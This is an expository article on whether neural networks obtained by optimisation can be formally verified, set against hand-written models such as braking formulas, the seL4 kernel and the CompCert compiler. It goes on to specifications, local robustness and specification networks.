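# Can a model obtained by optimisation be verified? Learned models compared with models written as equations and rules

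## Explicit models, implicit models and what it means to verify them

In engineering and computer science, verification means showing that a system behaves as it should in every case it may meet, including untested ones. Researchers developed it for programs, circuits and control systems that people design by hand. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the idea to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short program always stops and returns the factorial of its input. A year earlier, Turing had described "unorganized machines", a simple ancestor of today's neural networks. The two subjects then had almost no contact until recently. Neural networks now help to drive cars and detect malware, so engineers and regulators need to know whether a model found by optimisation can be verified, and whether the resulting guarantee is comparable to a proof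 about a formula that a person wrote.

An *explicit model* is one whose rule a person wrote as an equation, a set of logical rules or a program, with reasons for each part. In an *implicit model*, an optimisation procedure set the parameters to fit data or earn a reward, and no reason is recorded for any of them. Both words have other technical uses. In *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022), for example, an "implicit layer" is a network step whose output is the solution of an equation. Here the words refer to where a model's rule came from, which is what matters for verification, and not to how the model computes its answer.

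### A rule for braking

A car is moving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes slow it at a constant rate of a m/s². Under an explicit rule, the car brakes when its distance to the obstacle is at most v²/(2a). The car needs v/a seconds to stop and its average speed while stopping is v/2, so it covers (v/a) × (v/2) = v²/(2a) metres. At v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a = 5 m/s², that is 40 m. The algebra holds for any positive speed and deceleration, so the rule does not have to be tested at each speed separately.

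The algebra assumes, however, that the brakes take effect as soon as the car reaches the threshold. With a reaction delay of 0.5 s, the car travels another 10 m at full speed, begins to brake 30 m from the obstacle, and hits it at 10 m/s. The derivation is correct, but only for a car without a delay. Adding a term Tv accounts for a delay of T seconds, though even then the rule assumes a level road, a known deceleration and a car that starts far enough away.

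*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves a much fuller version. Its model has two cars in one lane. The car in front may brake as hard as is physically possible, the brakes of the car behind may deliver anything between a guaranteed minimum and a maximum, and the controller runs at least once every T seconds. The safety condition compares the positions where the two cars would come to rest and adds a correction for the distance covered before the controller runs again. For a coasting car the correction is exactly Tv, which is the 10 m in the example. KeYmaera X, a program that checks every step of such a proof, confirmed that the cars never collide, however long the trip. The theorem includes its assumptions, so a reader can dispute them. Proofs about explicit models can also cover variations other than speed. *Adaptive Cruise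 Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011) proves that a control model prevents collisions among arbitrarily many cars, even when new ones join the lane.

The syllogism is a much older kind of explicit model. For example, every bus with faulty brakes must stay in the depot; this bus has faulty brakes; so this bus must stay in the depot. The conclusion follows from the argument's form. If everything in group A belongs to group B, and x is in A, then x is in B, whatever A, B and x are. But the conclusion is certain only if the premises are true. The argument "all birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" has the same valid form, but its first premise is false. In algebra as in logic, deduction carries truth from premises to conclusion, but someone still has to check the premises against the world by other means.

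### A network for braking

Instead of writing the rule themselves, engineers can collect many cases, each with a speed, a distance and the label "brake" or "do not brake", and fit a neural network to them. A network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds a number called a bias, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, most commonly the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Albarghouthi's smallest example has one input and computes max(0, 2x + 1). Practical networks arrange the neurons in layers, each of which feeds the next. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score for each possible answer, and the output is the answer with the highest score.

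Training sets the weights and biases (together, the parameters). The usual method is gradient descent, and one step of it on the tiny network above goes as follows:

1. Feed in an example. For x = 1 the network returns 3, while the label attached to this example is 2.
2. Measure the error, commonly as the square of the difference, which here is 1.
3. Work out how the error changes as each parameter changes. Here it rises at a rate of 2 for the weight and also 2 for the bias.
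4. Move each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1 the weight falls from 2 to 1.8 and the bias from 1 to 0.8.

The network now returns 2.6, and the squared error has dropped to 0.36. Training repeats this step many times over many examples. No person chose the value 1.8, and the only justification for it is that it reduced the error.

A model with a low average error may still not do what the engineers wanted. A ReLU has two straight pieces, so a network of ReLUs is *piecewise linear*, meaning that its inputs fall into regions and the output follows a single linear formula within each one. For example, a network that estimates stopping distance might have one linear piece covering speeds from 10 to 20 m/s at a deceleration of 5 m/s². The true curve is v²/10. If the training speeds are spread evenly over that range, the straight line with the smallest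 average squared error is about 3v − 21.7. At 20 m/s it gives 38.3 m, but the car needs 40 m. Squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, although only an underestimate leads to a collision.

A person who notices this can replace 21.7 with 20. The new line exceeds the true stopping distance by 3v − 20 − v²/10. This equals (v − 10)(20 − v)/10, which is never negative between 10 and 20, so the amended piece does not underestimate the stopping distance at any of the infinitely many speeds in its range.

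That small proof matters for the whole subject because a trained network is also a precise formula, open to mathematical reasoning, although people often describe such networks as too vague or inscrutable for it. Albarghouthi states that neural networks are programs, and Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, describes a deep network in crude terms as a tangle of if-then-else statements that no person would be likely to write. The formula comes with no recorded reason why it does what somebody wanted. Unlike the 2 in v²/(2a), which was derived, the 21.7 came only from fitting the model.

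Learned models often lack a written requirement too. The proof about 3v − 20 was possible because the curve v²/10 had already been written down. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) write in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* that trained models "lack requirements specification" and "lack design specification", because developers start from data instead of a requirement and the models have too many parameters for engineers to specify by hand. As a partial remedy, they propose treating carefully specified test data as the requirement and training data as the design. In their example, fine daylight scenes make up 40% of the test data, and the model should recognise 90% of pedestrians in those scenes. This requirement is definite, but it only sets a frequency and doesn't specify which pedestrians the model may miss.

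Many models sit between the two poles:

- A *decision tree* asks a chain of questions such as "is the speed above 17 m/s?" and "is the distance below 30 m?". People can read it, yet an algorithm chose the thresholds from data. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, report that researchers at first left single trees aside because they are so much easier to verify than networks. Models that combine many trees are another matter, and now have verification methods of their own.
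- In a *fitted equation*, an engineer derives v²/(2a) and then estimates a from brake trials, so the form has a reason and the constant has a data set.
- A hand-written controller may contain constants that somebody tuned on a test track until the ride felt right.

Some networks are also derived from explicit models. Albarghouthi describes one for avoiding collisions between aircraft that compresses a very large table of rules, and the network can still be compared with that table. It helps to ask whether someone can explain why any given number in a model has the value it has.

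### Specification, verification, testing and validation

A *specification* is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Albarghouthi writes it in two parts, a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. For the straight piece of the braking network, the precondition is that v lies between 10 and 20, and the postcondition is that the output is at least v²/10. Nobody can write a postcondition that defines a picture of a cat, so researchers on image classifiers usually prove *local robustness* instead. This property requires the predicted class to stay the same for every image within a given distance of a chosen image (for instance, every image in which no pixel differs by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1). Researchers disagree about whether such substitutes capture enough of what people want. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *TIGARS*,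 a study of how to assure autonomous road vehicles, suspect that some vision models are intrinsically unverifiable against the properties that matter for safety, while models that plan a route or manoeuvre may allow usable specifications.

*Verification* is an argument that a model meets its specification on every input in a stated set. Wing writes the claim as M ⊨ P, "model M satisfies property P", and puts the assumptions in front of it, with E for the environment of a control system and D for the data on which a learned model will operate. A *counterexample* is an input in the stated set on which the model violates the specification, and one is enough to refute the claim. For the unamended line 3v − 21.7, the speed v = 20 is a counterexample.

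*Testing* means running the model on chosen or sampled inputs and looking for failures. *Validation* means checking that the specification and its assumptions fit the world and the purpose, which no proof about the model can settle. The half-second delay was a failure of validation. Prebet and colleagues found another in a public highway simulator, where the default "brake" action only lowers a target speed by one notch. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would speed up when it "braked", because its new target would be 15 m/s. A theorem that assumes braking slows the car does not apply to such a car, so they trained a new network that controlled the acceleration directly. Wing points out that, with learned models, the assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones used to build the model, which would make the check circular. She suggests testing those assumptions separately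 with statistical tools.

Real networks have too many pieces for hand algebra, so people use a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification or to find an input that breaks it. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "not proved" is sound but useless, and one that always answers "proved" is complete but misleading, because it also accepts every false property.

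Practical verifiers that sacrifice a guarantee tend to sacrifice completeness, which means they can fail to prove a property that holds. Consider x − x for x between 0 and 1. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each term will compute a range from −1 to 1, and cannot prove that the result stays below 0.5. Its range is sound because it contains the true value, but the verifier raises a false alarm, and someone must then look for a more precise method. Urban and Miné treat soundness as a requirement on every formal method. They add that soundness for networks usually refers to exact real arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds its results.

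### What tests can bound and what proofs can bound

Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, use bounds to explain the difference between testing and verification. If testing finds n inputs on which a system fails, then at least n such inputs exist. This is a lower bound on the number of failures, but anyone who has to vouch for the system needs an upper bound. A completed proof provides one by showing that no input in the stated set fails. A proof over part of the set confines any failures to the rest. Random sampling can put an upper bound on the failure *rate*, with a stated confidence, if the samples resemble the inputs met in use. This limit of testing was known long before machine learning, and Goodfellow and Papernot quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

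The networks that Prebet and colleagues trained to follow another car show how wide the gap can be. These networks learned from a reward in the simulator and chose between braking, idling and accelerating. The first was trained in traffic where the car in front rarely braked hard, and it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs in which that car did brake hard. For a second network, with only two layers of 16 neurons, they added random emergency stops to the training. It completed 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without crashing.

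Prebet and colleagues then gave the network to a verifier, which after 1.9 hours returned 11,059 regions of inputs on which the chosen action broke the proved safety condition. They started one simulation from each region, and 8,713 of them ended in a crash when the car in front braked. In 40 of the starting situations, even immediate braking led to a crash. They traced this to the simulator's coarse time steps, but almost all of the network's crashes persisted at a finer resolution. These results refute the claim that the network is safe wherever the specification applies. They don't estimate how often it would crash on a road, because the verifier searched for unsafe inputs without considering how likely each situation was. From their work on the first network, Prebet and colleagues suspect that the tests missed so many failures because the simulator draws its starting conditions from a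 small part of those that the specification allows.

### Questions to ask of any guarantee

A claim that someone has verified a model is therefore hard to assess without knowing which property the proof concerns and which inputs it covers. Proving that a system never collides is very different from proving that a classifier keeps its answer when the pixels change slightly. A proof of local robustness covers the neighbourhood of one image, and, as Goodfellow and Papernot observe, nobody can list all the images around which a classifier ought to be stable.

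Guarantees also differ in their degree of certainty. A guarantee may be a deduction that a person can follow, a deduction that relies on a verifier being sound, or a probability that depends on how somebody drew the samples. It may describe an equation, a network over the real numbers, the same network running with rounded arithmetic on a particular chip, or the whole car. The proof about 3v − 20 is modest in all these respects. It shows, by school algebra that a person can follow, that the formula on paper never underestimates the stopping distance for speeds from 10 to 20 m/s and a deceleration of exactly 5 m/s².

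## What symbolic proof achieves for models that people write

Engineers have gone well beyond single formulas like v²/(2a) and completed machine-checked proofs for an operating-system kernel, a compiler and several distributed storage systems. Other people then used these systems or tried to break them. These cases provide a standard for judging learned models because the engineers and their critics recorded how much work the proofs took and which faults were found later.

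### One loop, proved correct

A program can repeat a step any number of times, so nobody can prove it correct by following each run. For example, a loop might add up a car's stopping distance second by second, for brakes that slow the car by 2 m/s every second. If the speed falls from u to u − 2 during one second, the average speed is u − 1, so the car covers u − 1 metres.

```
u := v
d := 0
while u > 0:
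    d := d + (u - 1)
    u := u - 2
```

The precondition is that the initial speed v is an even whole number and not negative. The postcondition is that d equals v²/4 when the loop ends, which is v²/(2a) for a = 2. The link between them is an *invariant*, a statement that holds before the loop starts and that every pass through the loop preserves. Here the invariant is that u is even and not negative, and that 4d + u² = v². The proof has four steps:

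1. Before the first pass, u = v and d = 0, so 4d + u² = v².
2. A pass replaces d with d + u − 1 and u with u − 2. The left-hand side becomes 4(d + u − 1) + (u − 2)², which multiplies out to 4d + u², the same value as before. A pass happens only when u is above 0, and an even number above 0 is at least 2, so u never drops below 0.
3. The loop ends when u is no longer above 0. Since u is not negative either, it must be 0, which leaves 4d = v².
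4. Each pass lowers u by 2, so the loop does end.

The loop runs ten times for a speed of 20 and a thousand times for a speed of 2,000, and the same few lines of proof cover both. The proof does not cover v = 5, which the precondition excludes. At that speed the loop returns 6 m although the car needs 6.25 m, because the last pass takes the speed from 1 to −1, as if the car rolled backwards. The proof also assumes that d can be arbitrarily large. In C, a signed 32-bit integer cannot hold the answer once v reaches 92,682. No car goes that fast, but a proof about the C code has to exclude such speeds explicitly.

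A proof about a real program takes thousands of such steps, and people make mistakes, so they write long proofs in a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step. KeYmaera X checked the proof for the two cars in one lane. People still have to find the invariants.

### The seL4 kernel

A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware, so one mistake in it can undo the protection of everything else. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe their proof of a microkernel of that name, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to write an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do. A second, more detailed specification adds the data structures and algorithms. They proved that the C code *refines* the detailed specification, which refines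 the abstract one. To prove refinement, they defined a relation between the states of the lower and upper levels, and showed that every step at the lower level has a corresponding step at the upper level that preserves the relation. The abstract specification therefore allows everything the C code can do, even when the programs running on the kernel are malicious.

The proof uses more than 150 invariants. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type. Any part of the kernel could break such a property, so the team had to show that every operation preserves it. Work on the invariants took 80% of the effort in the step from the abstract to the detailed specification.

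The proof is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, with 11 spent on seL4 itself and 9 on general tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues estimated that the proof for a second kernel of the same kind would take only 6 person-years.

The proof of the C code exposed 144 defects, after student projects and an early port to another processor had exposed 16. Many were simple slips. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF to signal that no interrupt is active, but in one place the code compared the result with NULL. A kernel already in use by students thus still contained many errors, some of which could crash it or open a security hole. The two counts do not measure how much a determined testing campaign would have missed, because nobody had run one.

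The 2009 theorem explicitly left out about 1,200 lines of start-up code and assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. A later paper by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so on some processors users no longer have to trust the compiler. The current list of assumptions, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, still includes the assembly code, the start-up code and the management of caches. It also includes an assumption that the developers know to be false, that the hardware model contains every channel through which secrets could leak. The model has no timing channels, so the proof that secrets do not leak does not cover them.

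The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code, now about 10,000 lines, since the proof was finished in 2009. Over the same period, small defects appeared in every class of unverified code that the proof relies on. This is the developers' account of their own product, but outsiders who examined other verified systems found much the same pattern.

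### CompCert under random testing

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. The proof shows that if the compiler produces machine code, that code behaves as the C program allows. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) put CompCert through a test that every other compiler they tried had failed. Their program Csmith writes random valid C programs. If a program gives different outputs when compiled by two compilers, at least one of the compilers has a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

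CompCert's results differed from one part of the compiler to another:

- In the *middle end*, which transforms and optimises the program, the proof applied and Csmith found no wrong-code bugs, although Yang and colleagues found such bugs in the middle end of every other compiler. By early 2011 they had spent about six years of processor time on CompCert.
- The *front end*, which reads the C source, lay partly outside the proof at first, and Csmith found silent wrong-code errors there. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover some of the conversions involved.
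- The *description of the processor* omitted a limit. One PowerPC instruction has only 16 bits for an offset, but the formal model allowed any size, so CompCert could emit an instruction that does not exist. The assembler, a separate program, rejected it.
- In the *back end*, which produces the machine instructions, later tests exposed missing cases after the developers had added 64-bit integers. A CompCert developer, replying to Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, recalled that the compiler would simply stop with an internal error.

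None of these findings contradicts the theorem. It covers only the code that the compiler produces, and a compiler that stops has produced none. Failing to compile a program is still a fault, but a much less dangerous one than compiling it into code that computes the wrong answer.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

A distributed system spreads its work over several computers that exchange messages, any of which may fail at any time. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested three systems with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar). They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. They found none in the distributed protocols, which are the hardest part to get right by hand and were the main subject of the proofs.

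Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the operating system, the network and the disk. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. These last five matter more than their number suggests, because a correct proof of a wrong specification establishes the wrong thing, and a faulty tool can report a proof that does not exist. But testers can also use a list of assumptions to decide where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit aimed at these assumptions, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

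### How much code automatic verifiers settle

Few projects can spend 20 person-years on a proof. Automatic verifiers search for invariants themselves, but they usually check much narrower properties than "the kernel does exactly what its specification allows". *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports the latest results of SV-COMP, an annual competition between such tools. A task consists of a program and a property, such as that an integer never overflows or that the program always terminates. Each tool has 15 minutes of processor time per task to answer "true" or "false". For many kinds of task, it must also supply a witness, such as an invariant, which a separate program tries to confirm.

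In SV-COMP (2026), the overall winner, UAutomizer, solved 16,550 of 36,402 tasks in C, or 45%. CPAchecker solved 21,632, or 59%, but came second because the scoring gives more points for a proof than for a counterexample and balances the categories. These totals do not represent ordinary code very well. In the largest category, where the task is to determine whether a program can reach a forbidden point, nearly half the tasks belong to a single group named "Hardness", according to the results page.

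The category closest to everyday software tests narrow properties of real C code, drawn from Linux device drivers, standard command-line tools and code from Amazon and Intel. With a quarter of an hour per task, the winner, Mopsa, solved 1,920 of 4,394 tasks (44%) without a wrong answer. Rice's theorem rules out a tool that settles all such questions for all programs, but many of the unsolved tasks may only need better methods or more time.

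The verifiers' answers are reliable but not infallible. UAutomizer declared three faulty programs correct and raised seven false alarms. JBMC, the winner among the Java tools, gave 1,033 correct answers and 13 wrong proofs. An implementation of a sound method can contain errors that make it unsound, and verifiers for neural networks have had such errors too. Because a wrong proof is more dangerous than a false alarm, the competition deducts 32 points for a wrong proof and 16 for a false alarm.

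### Proof as a social process

In 1979 the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program proofs would never earn the trust that people place in mathematics. They wrote that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, retold it, simplified it and used the result elsewhere. They expected nobody to read proofs about programs, because these are long and shallow. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to a verifier and returns hours later to 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". They also doubted that methods for small algorithms would extend to large systems, which people constantly change and which have long, untidy specifications.

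Edsger Dijkstra had called an earlier version of the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Leslie Lamport replied that a community cannot decide by vote whether a theorem follows from its axioms. That is true, but De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were asking why anyone should believe that a particular proof is free of mistakes.

The seL4 proof tests both positions. It is as unreadable as the critics predicted, with about 23 lines of proof for each line of C. But people don't have to read it to check it, because Isabelle/HOL checks the steps and a small separate program can check them again. Mechanical checking is very good at catching invalid steps, though it does little to show why a theorem is true. The critics underestimated how far it could replace reading. Forty years later, *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a post on the blog of Lipton, one of those critics, quoted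 the finding about CompCert's middle end.

Their worry about change has held up better. When Klein and colleagues added a request that combined several existing ones, the code took a day and the proof less than a week. Another new feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, 17% of the original effort. People also still need to read the specifications. The seL4 team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification during the first stage of the proof, about half to correct errors.

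### Proof and the physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof relates statements to one another, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show whether the machine behaves as the axioms describe. Fetzer concluded that people can verify an algorithm absolutely, as a piece of logic, but that any conclusion about what a computer will do depends on premises that no proof can establish.

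Ten computer scientists, among them Mark Ardis and Victor Basili, protested in a joint letter that Fetzer had attacked a claim that nobody in the field made. The two sides were closer on the logic than their tone suggests. The seL4 developers now concede in their documentation that proof offers no absolute guarantee about the physical world, and give the example of a cosmic ray that changes a bit in memory. CompCert's oversized offset is a concrete case, in which the reasoning about the formal processor was valid but the real processor differed from the formal one.

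Proof is still useful despite Fetzer's argument, because it narrows where a fault could lie from thousands of lines of code to the specification, the checker or a listed assumption, each of which engineers can inspect or test. They can also shorten the list of assumptions, as the seL4 team did when it removed the compiler from it. Testing has the same physical limit, since a chip that passed every test yesterday may fail today. Fetzer's objection applies equally to a braking formula and a trained network, because both run on hardware, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

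### Models of nature

Many explicit models describe natural systems. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that it is impossible to verify a numerical model of such a system, in the sense of showing that the model is true. Natural systems are open, which means that a model needs inputs that people know only in part. For instance, a groundwater model needs the properties of the rock between wells, but people have measured those properties only at the few wells that exist.

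Inferring that a model is true because its predictions match the measurements is a logical fallacy, since a false model might make the same predictions. Two errors can cancel, and quite different models can fit the same data. Oreskes and her co-authors therefore allowed only that observations can *confirm* a model to a degree.

Engineers who simulate physical systems use the word "verification" more narrowly. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as solving the equations correctly and validation as solving the correct equations. Its example is a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Modellers can check that a program solves its equations for ice flow accurately, but they have often simplified those equations to save computing time. They also don't know the friction between the ice and the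 ground, so they infer it from the speed of the ice's surface, then use the model to forecast how much ice will remain in 2100.

In these terms, the argument by Oreskes and her co-authors is about validation and does not affect proofs about equations and programs. It does refute the idea that a model is trustworthy about the world because a person wrote it as equations. A kernel is an easier subject than a glacier because a manufacturer can correct a processor that departs from its formal description, whereas a modeller who finds a mismatch with the ice can only change the model.

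### The yardstick

Explicit models therefore set a standard of certainty that a precisely described object meets a written specification, provided the stated assumptions hold. In the best cases, the description extends to the binary code and the assumptions fit on a page. Proving that a small kernel met a full specification took about nine times as much effort as designing and writing the kernel. An automatic verifier can prove narrower properties in minutes, but it does not always succeed.

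A learned model does not have to offer certainty about roads, patients or weather to match this, because no explicit model offers it either.

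## Arguments about whether a learned model has anything to be verified against

A proof needs a written specification, and people often train a network because they cannot write one. For example, nobody knows how to define a pedestrian as a list of conditions on pixels. Without a statement of what a pedestrian detector should do, a verifier has nothing to prove. Most people who reply to this objection accept that the full task has no specification, and look for narrower statements that are still worth proving.

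### The objection and how far it reaches

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the objection with a car that must slow down when a stop sign comes into view. To state this as a condition on pixels, somebody would have to describe the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign. Anyone who could do that could use the condition as a detector and would not need to train a network.

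This reasoning works for a yes-or-no question about images. A complete specification of "contains a stop sign" gives the answer for every image, so a program that evaluates it is already a classifier. The reasoning fails for tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, a sorted list must contain the same items as the original, in ascending order. People can write this specification without knowing how to sort, and it also applies to a network trained to sort. People also train networks for tasks whose rules they know, as Prebet and colleagues did for braking.

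A learned pedestrian detector lacks a complete specification because of the task, not the training, and a handwritten one would lack it too. Even ordinary software requests are hard to formalise. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a tool that translates a written request for a code change into a formal specification, then tries to prove that the tests supplied with the request contradict it. Over six runs on 349 tasks with such a contradiction, the tool found it in 1,301 of 2,094 attempts, or 62%. Some requests did not mention the disputed behaviour. But an audit of 99 wrong verdicts traced only 20% to a wrong or overly narrow specification and 69% to the step that matches the specification with the tests, so the failures are partly due to the tool itself.

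### Three versions of the objection

Goodfellow and Papernot wrote in 2017 that someone must define a classifier's legal inputs, meaning all the inputs it ought to classify correctly, before it can be verified. This set is often much larger than a test set. They concluded that "so far we only know how to test".

An early verifier for neural networks could handle only a single hidden layer and fewer than a dozen hidden neurons. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialised verifiers can now prove properties of networks with up to millions of neurons. Verification still requires a definition of legal inputs, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will meet in operation. *Towards Safety Verification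 of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports the same difficulty with networks that turn camera images into information for driving.

Wing is more concerned with the properties to be verified. She writes that nobody has yet formalised transparency or ethics, that perhaps nobody can, and that verification will be limited to what people can formalise. Even a property that people can formalise may suit one use of a network and not another. A network that finds cars on the road should recognise a dented car, but one that inspects new cars at a factory should treat the dent as important.

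These points have held up better than her view that learned models are inherently probabilistic and so need probabilistic reasoning. A trained classifier usually computes one fixed output for each input. Verifiers typically work with an ordinary precondition and postcondition, as Cordeiro and colleagues describe. Some requirements, such as equal approval rates for two groups of loan applicants, still need probability.

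In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) asked of the part of a vehicle that distinguishes people from other objects: "What is the specification for such a module?" They thought it might be impossible to write one for tasks that resemble a Turing test, in which a person judges whether a machine's answers could pass for a human's. They also considered a network with thousands of parameters hard to model, though verifiers have since handled far larger networks.

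Their proposed solution was to specify the whole vehicle instead of the network. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), write such a requirement for an emergency braking system as

G [vehicle moving ⇒ dist(vehicle, object) > Δ],

where G means "at all times" and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula is precise and does not mention pixels, but it does not tell engineers which mistakes the detector may make. Missing a distant pedestrian in one frame may be harmless, while missing a near one for a second may not. Seshia, Desai and colleagues can derive constraints on the network's inputs from the vehicle's requirement, but they describe these as guidance on where to search for counterexamples and not as a specification of the network.

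A proof about the whole vehicle also has to connect the scene in front of the camera with the image that reaches the network. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues propose using the simulators that developers often already have. Someone places a pedestrian in the simulated scene before the program draws the image, so "contains a pedestrian" has a definition. The resulting proof would cover only scenes that the simulator can draw.

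### Local robustness as a stand-in for correctness

Local robustness avoids the missing definition by starting from a known example x₀, such as a photograph of a pedestrian with pixel values between 0 and 1. A network f must satisfy f(x) = f(x₀) throughout a *norm ball*, the set of all inputs x with |x − x₀| ≤ ε. If |x − x₀| is the largest change in any single pixel and ε = 0.1, all the pixels may change by up to 0.1 at once. This requirement can be written without defining a pedestrian, but it assumes that such small changes cannot remove one from the photograph.

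The ball leaves out many changes that people barely notice. If a white handwritten digit on a black background moves one pixel to the right, some pixels at the edge of the stroke change from 0 to 1. The new image is then at distance 1 from the old one, which is ten times the radius, so the proof does not cover it. A photograph of a different pedestrian will also normally lie outside the ball.

Enlarging the ball does not solve this. At ε = 0.5, every ball contains the grey image whose pixels all equal 0.5. A network that classified a 3 and a 7 correctly, and was robust at that radius around both, would have to classify the grey image as both a 3 and a 7. Goodfellow and Papernot expected the region where the true class stays the same to be larger than the usual balls and less regular in shape.

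Robustness does not require the answer to be right either. A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is robust at every x₀ and every ε, because f(x) and f(x₀) are always equal. If engineers required the same stability around *every* input, only a constant network would pass. Any two images are at most 1 apart, so ten steps of at most 0.1 lead from a photograph of a pedestrian to one of an empty road. If no step of that size may change the class, both photographs must have the same class, and so must all other images. A useful global property therefore has to be weaker. One version that Cordeiro and colleagues mention allows the class to change only close to the boundary between classes.

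A better specification requires f(x) to equal the label a person gave x₀ for every x in the ball. The constant network fails this requirement on any photograph labelled "pedestrian". The labels define "pedestrian" one example at a time, and each proof extends one label to a small neighbourhood. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the usual practice is to treat small regions around the training inputs as an approximation of all the inputs the network will receive. Validation has to determine whether the approximation is good.

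### Requirements that do not define the task

Engineers can also write requirements that cover every input but only partly describe the task. Seshia, Desai and colleagues give the example of a network that approves loans. If applicant A earns more than applicant B and is otherwise identical, a network that approves B should also approve A. In symbols, x₁ ⪯ x₂ implies f(x₁) ⪯ f(x₂), where ⪯ means "ranks no higher than". Engineers can state this property, called *monotonicity*, without defining who deserves a loan.

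A simple fairness requirement has a similar form, in which the network must treat two applicants alike if they differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex. A network that refuses everyone meets both requirements. The fairness requirement also permits decisions based on other features closely linked to sex.

The best-known examples come from ACAS Xu, a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. It takes five measurements, such as distance, angles and speeds, and gives one of five pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict". According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for it. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This condition applies to ranges of measurements, so it covers far more than the inputs close to a few examples.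 But it does not determine which turn is right, and a network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy it.

Physical limits are another source of partial requirements. A network that estimates stopping distances should never return a negative number, and its estimate should not fall as the speed rises.

For controllers, engineers can write requirements that a constant network cannot pass. Suppose that y is a car's distance from the centre of its lane, with opposite signs on the left and right, and that the controller's correction u(y) moves the car to y + u(y). A simple *stability* requirement is

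|y + u(y)| ≤ 0.9|y|,

so each step removes at least a tenth of the error. After 22 steps, less than a tenth of the original error remains. A correction of zero fails because the error never shrinks, and any other constant fails because it pushes a centred car off the centre. The requirement is informative because it includes an equation for how the car moves. It also depends on that equation, and a car on ice may not move to y + u(y).

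### A second network as the specification

None of these requirements uses the concept of a stop sign. Xie and colleagues supply it with a second network, g, which they call a *specification network*. They train g only to recognise stop signs, then require that

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate",

where f is the network that controls the car. A verifier can then search for an image on which g answers "yes" and f does anything else. If it proves that no such image exists, f brakes for everything that g recognises as a stop sign.

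They tested the idea on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, using ten classes of each. In one experiment, the specification network recognised a single class, and the main network had to assign an image to that class whenever the specification network did. The networks were tiny. For traffic signs, the images measured 16 by 16 pixels, the main network had three hidden layers of 12 neurons, and the specification network had three of 5. Every traffic-sign network satisfied the requirement. For the digit networks, the verifier found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time.

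Xie and colleagues think the low resolution of the traffic-sign images explains the difference. Such a proof is also easy to obtain if the specification network g never answers "yes", because the requirement is then true of any f. Engineers therefore have to check separately that g recognises the signs.

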